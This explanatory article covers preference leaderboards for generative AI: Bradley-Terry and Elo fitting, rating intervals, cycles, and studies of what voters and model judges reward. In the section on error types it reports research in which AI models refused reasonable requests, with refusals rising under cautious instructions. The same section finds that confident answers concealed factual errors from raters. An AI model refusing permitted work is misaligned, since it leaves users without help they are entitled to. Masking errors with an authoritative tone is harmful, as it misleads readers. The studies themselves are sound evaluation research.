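# Single preference scores and separate-dimension benchmarks for generative models

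## What does a preference leaderboard measure?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Some prompts have a right answer, so an examiner can mark the model's reply. There is no right answer to a request for a birthday poem, a logo or a short film, so public comparisons of such outputs rely heavily on people's taste. The operator of a preference leaderboard shows people two outputs made from the same prompt and asks them to choose the better one. Each choice is called a preference vote, and the operator combines many votes into one number per model, called its aggregate preference score.

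### One vote

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the procedure on the best-known site of this kind. A visitor enters a prompt, and the site shows outputs from two models without naming them. The visitor votes for the output they prefer, and only then learns the models' names. The site draws a new pair for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast when they already know the names do not count towards the rankings.

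Voters get no list of criteria. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they asked only for a comparison because it is difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. They also supplied no prompts, because they wanted the questions that people actually bring to a chatbot. Their site had buttons for picking a winner, a tie or "both are bad".

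### The leaderboards in late 2026

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS, and later became a company, which was called LMArena for a time. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026) had 4,127,056 votes on 38 models on 9 January. By 29 November, Arena listed 88 image models and had 953,510 votes on art prompts alone. Its text-to-video list had 420,893 votes on 39 models in May 2026.

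Other operators run the same kind of contest. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks 165 image models, the newest from September 2026, and each of the top two has been in at least 13,000 comparisons. Design Arena ranks models for image generation and image editing, and a Chinese model placed sixth in both rankings in November, as reported in EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026). Among specialist versions, *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on answers to questions about the scientific literature, and its site hosted 47 models by January 2026. *DSArena* (2026) extends the format to whole data-science reports.

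Developers publicize their leaderboard ranks. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) put the model's rank in the headline and reported a gain of 79 "Elo" points over the previous version. Interpreting those points takes a little algebra.

### From votes to strengths

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

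$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in three votes out of four.

Nobody can observe the strengths, so the operator looks for the values under which the recorded votes are most probable. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of votes in which $i$ beat $j$, $n_{ij}=w_{ij}+w_{ji}$ for all votes between the two, and $W_i$ for the total wins of $i$. The probability of the whole record, the likelihood, is the product of one factor per vote:

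$$L=\prod_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln L=\sum_i W_i\ln p_i-\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\ln(p_i+p_j).$$

At the maximum the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is zero, which gives

$$\frac{W_i}{p_i}=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{n_{ij}}{p_i+p_j}.$$

Multiply both sides by $p_i$ and the condition has a plain reading: the wins that the strengths predict for each model must equal the wins it really had. Since $p_i$ appears on both sides, the equation has no direct solution. But one can put the current guesses into the right-hand side and solve for a new $p_i$:

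$$p_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{W_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}/(p_i+p_j)}.$$

The procedure does this for every model, rescales the strengths to keep their sum fixed, and repeats until they stop changing. No pass lowers the likelihood. The procedure fails if some model has never lost, because that model's best-fitting strength is infinite. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) guards against this with a small penalty on extreme strengths.

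Working leaderboards use the same likelihood with faster software, and LMArena has published its software as a package named Arena-Rank. They also reweight the votes. Arena's site deliberately shows closely matched pairs more often, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, which makes every pairing count equally.

The last step is cosmetic. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses a strength as

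$$R_i=1500+400\log_{10}p_i,$$

so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For any lead $d$, the chance of winning is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Microsoft's 79 points make the newer model the favourite in about 61% of votes against its predecessor. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven points over the runner-up come to 51%.

Few preference leaderboards still calculate their "Elo" scores with the chess procedure, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Zhao and colleagues point out that the results of this procedure can depend on the order of the games. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the scores.

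### A worked example

Suppose each pair of three models, A, B and C, gets 100 votes. A beats B 60 to 40, A beats C 80 to 20, and B beats C 70 to 30, so A has 140 wins in total, B has 110 and C has 50. Every strength starts at 1. In the first pass, the denominator for each model is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, and dividing wins by it gives strengths of 1.40 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.50 for C. In the second pass, A's denominator is 100/2.5 + 100/1.9 = 92.6, so its strength becomes 140/92.6 = 1.51, or 1.50 after rescaling.

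| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After pass 1 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| After pass 2 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| After pass 6 | 1.57 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Elo, with B placed at 1000 | 1077 | 1000 | 845 |

The fitted strengths predict that A beats B in 60.9% of votes, A beats C in 79.1% and B beats C in 70.9%. Each prediction differs slightly from the observed share because the strengths lie on a single scale, and the fit spreads the resulting error across the three pairings.

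### Ties, intervals and the missing zero

Voters do not always pick a winner. On SciArena, 1,746 votes were ties and another 587 were "both bad", and the formula has no term for either. Kargi and Salinas follow the usual convention of counting a tie as half a win for each side. Zhao and colleagues get the same effect by entering every vote twice and splitting the ties between the two models. The predicted "chance of winning" is therefore, strictly, an expected score in which a tie counts as half a win.

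Every rating also has sampling error, which operators report as a 95% confidence interval. They can estimate this interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the ratings to see how much they vary. Chiang and colleagues tried the bootstrap but chose a direct formula (the "sandwich" estimate), which holds in large samples even where the votes do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the three-model example, A's 77-point lead over B has a margin of error of about 59 points either way. Cutting that margin to a tenth would take a hundred times as many votes.

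Arena uses the intervals to calculate a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of models that might lie above it. In January 2026, the top three image models on LMArena scored 1243±5, 1236±6 and 1232±5, and their rank ranges were 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Arena regards two models as tied if their rank ranges overlap. This rule is generous because it ties the models at 1243 and 1232 even though their score intervals do not overlap.

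The absolute level of an Elo rating is arbitrary. Multiplying every strength by ten raises every rating by 400 but changes no predicted vote, because the factor cancels in $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The scale therefore needs a fixed reference point. On the Artificial Analysis list, this is apparently the image model FLUX.2 [dev], which sits at exactly 1000 with an interval of zero width. A rating of 1,527 on one site therefore cannot be compared with 1,195 on another, and ratios of ratings are meaningless. Arena nevertheless reports such a ratio in its art ranking, which puts the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, at 86% of the leader's score. The leader had 1,422 points, so the gap is about 200 points, and Qwen's picture should win roughly 24% of votes against the leader's. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but raise the 86% to 92%.

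Because a rating is based on comparisons between models, it doesn't measure whether a model is any good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. That kind of drift has little effect on a leaderboard built on comparisons, so the leaderboard cannot be used to detect it.

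### What the number estimates

The gap between two models' ratings estimates the chance that one model's output wins a vote against the other's, for a particular mix of prompts, raters and rival models. The gap can change if that mix changes.

The gap between two models' scores also depends on which other models are included, because the fit is a compromise between the results of all the pairings. In the example above, removing C reduces A's lead over B from 77 points to 70, even though the votes between A and B stay the same.

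Arena's raters and prompts both changed during 2026. Onlookers could vote on other people's videos until the video contest moved from the chat service Discord to Arena's own site; since March, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), only the prompt's author can vote. In May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into anonymous contests, which brought in longer, harder prompts and more coding. Voters in those chats also favoured the left-hand answer, so Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for this, and it adjusts for writing style in a similar way. The mix of prompts can affect the gap at the top of the leaderboard. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point on software prompts and by seven overall.

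Two versions of the same list show roughly how large such movements can be. Around June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 1339 and GPT Image 1.5 at 1265. A later version rates them at 1171 and 1105. This looks like a change of anchor, since the gap between them barely moved (74 points, then 66). But HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, which was level with GPT Image 1.5 in June, is now 85 points behind it, and a change of anchor can't explain that because it shifts all ratings equally. The model had just joined the list in June, so its first rating may have been based on few votes, or the prompts, voters or method may have changed. The confidence intervals would not have reflected such a change, because they cover only random variation among votes of the kind already collected.

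### The case for a single score

The people who run preference leaderboards have good reasons for using votes. Chiang and colleagues point out that most fixed tests ask closed questions, which is not how people use chatbots, and that the questions leak into training data over time. They add that for many complex tasks nobody can write down a correct answer, which a vote doesn't require. NVIDIA similarly recommends, in the guidance for its own arena software, using votes where the judgement is subjective and an automatic metric where there is a ground truth.

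Preference leaderboards are also hard to saturate. A test with 500 questions can't separate models that get all 500 right, but a better model can always beat the current best one in votes and raise its rating. LMArena argues that anonymous contests, changing prompts and a changing crowd reduce bias and reflect the range of real use. That claim is strongest for everyday chat, where the voter is also the person who wanted the answer. Chiang and colleagues also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts.

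The cost of a preference score depends on who needs it. A site that offers free access to expensive models can collect millions of votes from volunteers. A laboratory that wants to rate an unreleased model on its own has to find voters, and Kargi and Salinas call such campaigns costly and propose AI judges as a cheaper substitute. A buyer reading the finished table gets a single score for each model for free and can see the ranking at a glance.

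### One prompt, two pictures

A preference vote doesn't record what the voter was judging. Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door, with a black cat asleep in the basket". One model returns a picture with the red bicycle, blue door and black cat, but the cat has two tails and one handlebar runs into the door. The other returns a lovely evening scene in which every spoke is right, but the door is green and there is no cat.

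The cat picture is better on prompt alignment, which is how fully an output does what the prompt asked. The evening picture is better on coherence, which for images and video means freedom from odd, broken or impossible-looking elements. (For text, coherence means orderly and consistent writing.) Preference is how much the voter likes the output overall, which depends on both of these qualities as well as colour, mood and anything else the voter notices.

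The wording of the operator's question may affect which image voters choose. When Artificial Analysis launched its image contest in 2024, it asked people to choose the image that best represents the prompt, and a voter who takes that literally will choose the cat. Arena's *How It Works* asks which answer best fits the voter's needs. Someone who wants a postcard will choose the evening scene, while someone illustrating a story about a cat can hardly use it. Whichever image a voter chooses, the site records one win and one loss.

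## How can one score hide the difference between two models?

A voter who chooses between the two-tailed cat and the evening scene with no cat is weighing one fault against another. A short formula can describe that choice and show what information is lost when an operator combines many such votes into a rating.

### A vote as a weighted sum

People can judge an output on several dimensions, which are separate criteria such as prompt alignment and coherence. Suppose that each model has a score on every dimension, and call the full set of scores its profile. A voter compares two outputs on each dimension, multiplies each difference by the weight that the dimension has for them, and adds up the results. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the scores of models X and Y on dimension $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that dimension, then

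$$P(X \text{ beats } Y)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k(x_k-y_k)\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The weights add up to 1. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability: a total of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive total gives nearly 100%. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons by the same kind of sum, with each prompt supplying its own weights. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys versions of that model that include such weighted differences.

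Suppose X scores one unit higher than Y on alignment and one unit lower on coherence. One unit of the total equals $400/\ln 10$ Elo points, or about 174.

| Weight on alignment | Weight on coherence | Total | X's share of votes | X's lead, to the nearest 10 Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 170 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% | −170 |

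Neither model changes from row to row. With equal weights they tie, although anyone who cared about only one dimension would clearly prefer one model. Collecting more votes won't reveal this difference, because it only narrows the confidence interval around a score difference of zero.

A lead of 70 points is just as ambiguous. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, X would also win 60% of votes if it were 0.4 units ahead on both dimensions. The original X would win almost as many, 59%, if 70% of voters judged only alignment and the other 30% judged only coherence.

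If every voter uses the same weights, the Bradley-Terry model can fit such votes perfectly, with $\sum_k w_k x_k$ as the logarithm of X's strength. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the models differ in only one way.

### Where the weights come from

These weights come from the prompts people enter and from what raters care about or happen to notice, not from a decision by the leaderboard's operators. Suppose that alignment has a weight of 0.9 for prompts requesting shop signs and diagrams, but only 0.2 for prompts requesting moody landscapes. X then wins 69% of the votes on signs and diagrams and 35% of those on landscapes. X leads overall as long as signs and diagrams make up more than about 43% of the votes, so Y overtakes it if visitors enter enough landscape prompts.

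Rankings of real models change with the topic of the prompt. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 LMArena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. The paper ranked the models within each topic and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. These rankings use plain win rates, which don't adjust for the strength of opponents, so some of the changes may reflect which opponents each model happened to face, although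 minimax-m1's record in mathematics is hard to explain that way.

The evidence on language is weaker. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found that the overall top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average when models were ranked separately for each language family. But the study included any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes among 52 models give each model only about two contests. Chance alone could produce large moves in groups of that size. The paper also treats a 50-point rating gap as a 53% chance of winning, when the Elo formula gives 57%, which makes the overall ranking look less informative than it is.

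Raters also differ in which models they prefer. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulated voters whose tastes followed LMArena's 20 largest prompt categories. When tastes within each group were similar, the top four or five models on the Bradley-Terry list under-represented some groups.

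Excluding raters who disagree with the majority can remove careful people as well as careless ones. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates a figure for how closely each rater's votes follow the overall ranking, and proposes warning or excluding raters whose figure is low or negative. This should catch people who vote at random. But if most voters comparing X and Y favour alignment, a careful person who always judges by coherence would also get a negative figure.

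### Repeated prompts

Repeated prompts can also shift the weights, because each repetition adds weight to whatever the prompt tests. In the LMArena votes, Jung and colleagues found 205 near-identical questions about the number of r's in "strawberry" and more than 1,000 bare greetings. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting contests, even though the replies often hardly differed.

Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far repeated prompts can move a model's rating. They took 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set chosen to separate strong models, along with answers from 17 models. Instead of human raters, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which compared each pair of answers eight times, four times in each order. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the 17 models, and it ranked first. When the researchers added 250 copies of prompts on which it had done badly, the model fell in the Elo ranking,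 although its answers had not changed.

An Elo rating reflects average performance, so a model gains most by improving at the skill that the prompts weight most heavily on average. In a simulation by the same researchers, a new model could join only if it ranked first. When Elo determined the ranking, successive models specialized in the skill that the starting prompts happened to test most, at the expense of other skills.

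Their alternative treats evaluation as a game with three players:

- The prompt player picks a prompt, and scores when the two answers to it differ clearly in quality, whichever is better.
- The "king" picks a model, and scores when the judge prefers that model's answer.
- The "rebel" picks a challenger, and scores when the judge prefers the challenger's answer. Picking the king's own model costs the rebel a point.

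Players may choose at random, with any probabilities. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the other two players keep their strategies. The best models therefore score zero and the rest below zero.

A second copy of a prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so it shouldn't affect the ratings. There is a catch, because a game can have many equilibria and the researchers need a rule for choosing one. The usual rule looks for the most even spread of probability. If one prompt appears once and another appears nine times, an even spread gives them 10% and 90%, and the copies count after all. Liu and colleagues therefore measure evenness across distinct prompts. For exact copies, the measure in their experiments comes to

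$$H=1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the total probability of all copies of prompt $c$. It is largest when every distinct prompt has the same total, however many copies it has. Under these ratings Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed in first place even with 500 added copies.

The guarantee covers only exact copies. When the researchers added small random differences to the copies, the rankings changed gradually, even with 1,000 copies. They also warn that Gemini may have favoured its own answers, so the experiment is a test of the rating method and a poor guide to which model was best.

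There is also a case for counting repeats. If a hundred people ask for help with the same programming task, that is evidence of demand, which a rating that ignores repetition leaves out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that disregarding repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. Their ratings in effect replace the crowd's weights with a set that relies heavily on a small number of prompts that separate the leading models. Those weights suit a buyer with hard and varied tasks better than one who wants to know what most visitors like.

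### Cycles

So far each voter has added up the differences. Now suppose voters choose whichever output wins on more dimensions, and three models have the profiles X (3, 1, 2), Y (2, 3, 1) and Z (1, 2, 3).

| Contest | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 1 | X, 2 to 1 | X |
| Y against Z | Y, 2 to 1 | Y, 3 to 2 | Z, 3 to 1 | Y |
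| Z against X | X, 3 to 1 | Z, 2 to 1 | Z, 3 to 2 | Z |

Suppose voters always prefer model X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If each pair gets 100 votes, every model wins 100 and loses 100. A Bradley-Terry fit must reproduce those totals, so it gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, even though the votes for each pair were unanimous.

Cycles can also arise when voters don't count dimensions. If each voter judges by one dimension, picked at random, and follows the logistic formula, each of the same three models still beats the next in a circle, with 53% of the votes.

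No set of single scores can represent a cycle, because scores always put the models in an order. Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting parameters. A field of $n$ models has $n(n-1)/2$ pairings, each with its own win probability, while a Bradley-Terry fit has only $n-1$ free parameters. For the 88 models on Arena's image list, the fit has 87 parameters for 3,828 pairings. Giving each competitor more than one number removes this limitation. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) mentions a two-dimensional Bradley-Terry model, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly with a model of this general type.

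*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test, which converts each win probability $P$ into log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, and adds them up around a loop of models, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Single scores can reproduce the votes exactly only if the sum is zero for every loop. Otherwise the fit discards the part of the log-odds that makes the sums nonzero, which can change the ranking even when no models beat one another in a cycle. In a case based on one of Xing's examples, A beats B by 60 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 88 to 12. A beats both other models but has 120 total wins to B's 128. When all pairs have equally many votes, a Bradley-Terry ranking follows total wins, so B comes first.

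Near-copies of a model can distort a ranking too. Suppose the cycle above also includes a twin of Z, which ties with Z and gets the same results as Z against X and Y. With 100 votes per pair, Y now has 200 wins, Z and its twin have 150 each, and X has 100. The three-way tie has become a lead of about 183 points for Y over X, and the ratings predict that Y will win 74% of votes against X, even though X still wins all of them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can easily crowd a leaderboard by releasing several variants of one model.

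Game-based ratings handle copies better. Liu and colleagues show that rock, paper and scissors all keep a rating of zero when rock appears twice. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that ties four 2024 models for first place on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, did especially well at generating code, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarizing. The tie avoids ranking specialists against one another, but readers would still need the score for each task to choose between them.

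Khalaf and colleagues study maximal lotteries, which assign each model a probability instead of ranking the models in a single order. The probabilities are chosen so that a model drawn at random does not lose on average to any rival. Adding copies of a model does not change the other models' probabilities, but the result still depends on who votes. In their example, English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to both its rivals, while Spanish-speaking voters' preferences form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery always picks model 1. If they cast 40%, it picks model 1 only about 45% of the time.

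The evidence on cycles in real votes is mixed. Xing found a circular component in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than chance would explain. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, looked at sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of such sets from Chatbot Arena and in 57% from a smaller dataset. However, the smaller dataset had only about 52 votes per pair, and a statistical test found no significant inconsistency in either dataset.

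A single score distorts the predicted odds between two models more than it distorts their ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order. The error matters mainly to someone deciding whether an upgrade is worthwhile, because the published gap probably understates how often the better version wins.

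### When one score is enough

If model X is ahead of model Y on every dimension, any set of positive weights puts X first, so every buyer should choose X. For example, a model that leads by 1 unit on alignment and 0.5 on coherence wins between 62% and 73% of votes, depending on the weights.

When each model is ahead on something, the single score still gives the right order for a user whose weights match those behind the votes. The match needn't be exact. If X leads by $a$ on alignment and trails by $b$ on coherence, X is the better choice whenever the user's weight on alignment is above

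$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With a lead of 3 and a deficit of 0.5, the threshold is 14%, and almost everyone who cares about alignment at all should choose X. When the lead and deficit are both one unit, as in the first example, the threshold is 50%, and users with ordinary differences in taste should choose different models. Someone who sees only the two ratings can't work out $a$ or $b$, so they can't tell which case applies.

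## What do overall votes reward, and what do they miss?

Nobody records how much weight voters give each criterion, but researchers can estimate it. They collect overall judgements of a set of outputs, get scores for the same outputs on separate criteria, and work out which criteria best predict the overall judgements. The estimates depend on who does the scoring and on how much the outputs differ.

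### Ten kinds of error

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) lists ten faults that an answer to almost any request should avoid: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, posing as a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring a required format or length, irrelevance, factual error, misstating something in the request (which the paper calls inconsistency), and self-contradiction.

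The researchers asked four language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added the reference answer that came with each request. One group of paid raters marked whether each of the 900 answers had each fault. A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Keeping the groups apart was useful because people who have just searched for errors give them more weight. When the raters who looked for faults also gave overall scores, almost every fault correlated more strongly with their scores than with the other group's.

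The researchers then predicted the overall score $y$ from the faults, with $e_k=1$ if an answer had fault $k$ and 0 if it didn't:

$$\hat{y}=b_0-\sum_k b_k e_k.$$

Each weight $b_k$ is the number of points a fault takes off the score when the other faults stay the same. The weights come from the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. Six of the ten faults kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

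The four faults with zero weight were also the rarest, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much people mind them. With the penalty the researchers chose, the standard Lasso gives zero weight to a fault that appears in 0.5% of answers, even if it lowers the score by two points.

The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters forgave the errors or didn't notice them. The fault-checkers earned 60 pence per pair of answers and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, while the overall scorers earned 30 pence and had no such instructions. Leaderboards have the same problem, because a vote doesn't show whether the voter missed an error or didn't mind it.

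Models with nearly the same overall score can differ in how often they make particular mistakes. Falcon 40B averaged 3.79 overall and MPT 30B averaged 3.76. But raters marked about 8% of Falcon's answers as misstating the request, compared with 3% of MPT's, and 7% as irrelevant, compared with 2%. MPT did slightly worse on facts, at 5.6% against Falcon's 4.2%.

### Confident answers

The fault marks also have problems. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the one it was paired with more than 97% of the time. They also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, although a true statement is still true when it answers the wrong request, and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting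 didn't get worse. This looks like a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an output affects how they judge its separate dimensions.

Next the researchers tested whether a confident tone has a similar effect. They gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. They also used instructions to write in simple or complex language. Raters marked faults in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table covers factual errors but not refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

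| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per row, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance, and they weren't blind to their own hypothesis. The difference between the columns is harder to dismiss. For authoritative answers, raters reported errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. (Wu and Aji, who gave raters deliberately flawed answers, also found that style could outweigh facts.)

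A third group of raters judged how assertive each answer was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall scores. The correlation for complex language was 0.53. Good answers may sound more confident, so the first correlation doesn't show that a confident tone accounts for most of a score. The rating form also asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people are likely to call an answer persuasive if they already think it is good. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, but the authoritative instruction raised scores only slightly.

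All of these models date from 2023, and the largest had 52 billion parameters. The error rates are out of date, because current models make different mistakes and probably fewer of them on requests this simple. The finding about raters may still hold, because fluent and confident answers have become more common. Hosking and colleagues suspected that training on such scores was part of the reason.

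### Votes on real prompts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analyzed about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena. They used 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity, length and freedom from severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers on nearly all of them, and a word count measured length. For each property $i$, the researchers recorded $\phi_i=1$ if answer A was better or had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. They then fitted

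$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big),$$

which is the weighted sum from the previous section with each difference reduced to its sign. The value $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ is the chance that an answer wins if property $i$ is its only advantage. Li and colleagues fitted the same formula to the choices of 32 language models acting as model judges, which are AI models used in place of human raters.

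| Only advantage | Chance of winning a person's vote | Chance of winning with GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Having fewer severe errors added about 91 Elo points when people judged and 202 when GPT-4-Turbo did. Minor errors made no difference with either judge.

Some of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers also used GPT-4-Turbo to mark the errors. A voter who disagreed with it about a fact would seem not to care about errors, while GPT-4-Turbo's own choices were likely to match its marks. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it had marked.

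What people rewarded depended on the prompt. When asking for advice, they most liked answers that were informative, long and well formatted. When a prompt expressed an opinion, they most liked answers that supported it. On questions of knowledge, they most liked answers without severe errors. Voters disliked answers that admitted a limitation, especially in casual conversation and after unsafe requests.

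Li and colleagues also tested their estimates by telling models to show the properties that people liked most or least. Two of the researchers then compared each model's answers to 80 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to show the three least popular properties cut its win rate from 23.75% to 3.75%. Telling models to show the three most popular properties raised win rates by at most 3.75 points and made no difference for two of the four models.

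Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, found a similar dependence on the task. Their method, PROFILE, takes one factor at a time and counts the pairs in which the preferred output has more of it ($C$), the pairs in which it has less ($D$), and the ties ($T$). The factor's score is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D+T}.$$

People most liked summaries of Reddit posts that kept the intent and formality of the original. Among answers to questions, they most liked those that answered what was asked. The scores don't hold other factors constant, so some of the effect attributed to length comes from the extra facts that a longer text usually contains.

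The researchers then asked language models to write outputs that would deserve each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 mainly wrote longer outputs for higher scores, whatever the task. GPT-4o's order of priorities had a rank correlation with people's of only 0.16 when it wrote summaries, compared with 0.82 when it judged them.

An overall vote would barely have revealed the problem with GPT-4o's writing. The researchers showed people 90 pairs of its summaries, and in 72% of the pairs most raters preferred the summary GPT-4o wrote for the higher score. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 76%, even though its priorities were less like people's (0.11) than GPT-4o's were. People accepted the longer summaries often enough to make the models look well matched to human taste.

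A model can have priorities similar to people's and still make different choices. When one version of the model Tulu 2.5 judged summaries, its priorities had a correlation of 0.64 with people's, but it chose the same summary as they did only 52% of the time.

### Pictures

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images from 14 open models. One person rated each pair overall and separately on six dimensions: aesthetics, visual artifacts, anatomy, style, object adherence (whether the image contains what the prompt names) and composition (whether those things are in the right places).

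People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. If that holds generally, the evening scene with no cat has a good chance of beating the two-tailed cat. However, composition is also part of prompt alignment, and it did matter to these raters. Object adherence may also have decided few comparisons because both pictures usually contained the right objects, however much people would mind a missing cat. Since the same person gave all seven ratings, a halo effect could have strengthened all the correlations.

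Two model judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the same pairs. Aesthetics predicted both judges' overall ratings, as it did people's, but Claude's overall ratings also closely tracked object adherence. GPT-4o's ratings of the six attributes were only weakly correlated with one another. Parthasarathy and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o doesn't connect the attributes as people do. Another explanation is that its ratings are noisy, which would also weaken the correlations. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34 for style, 0.50 for object adherence and 0.46 overall.

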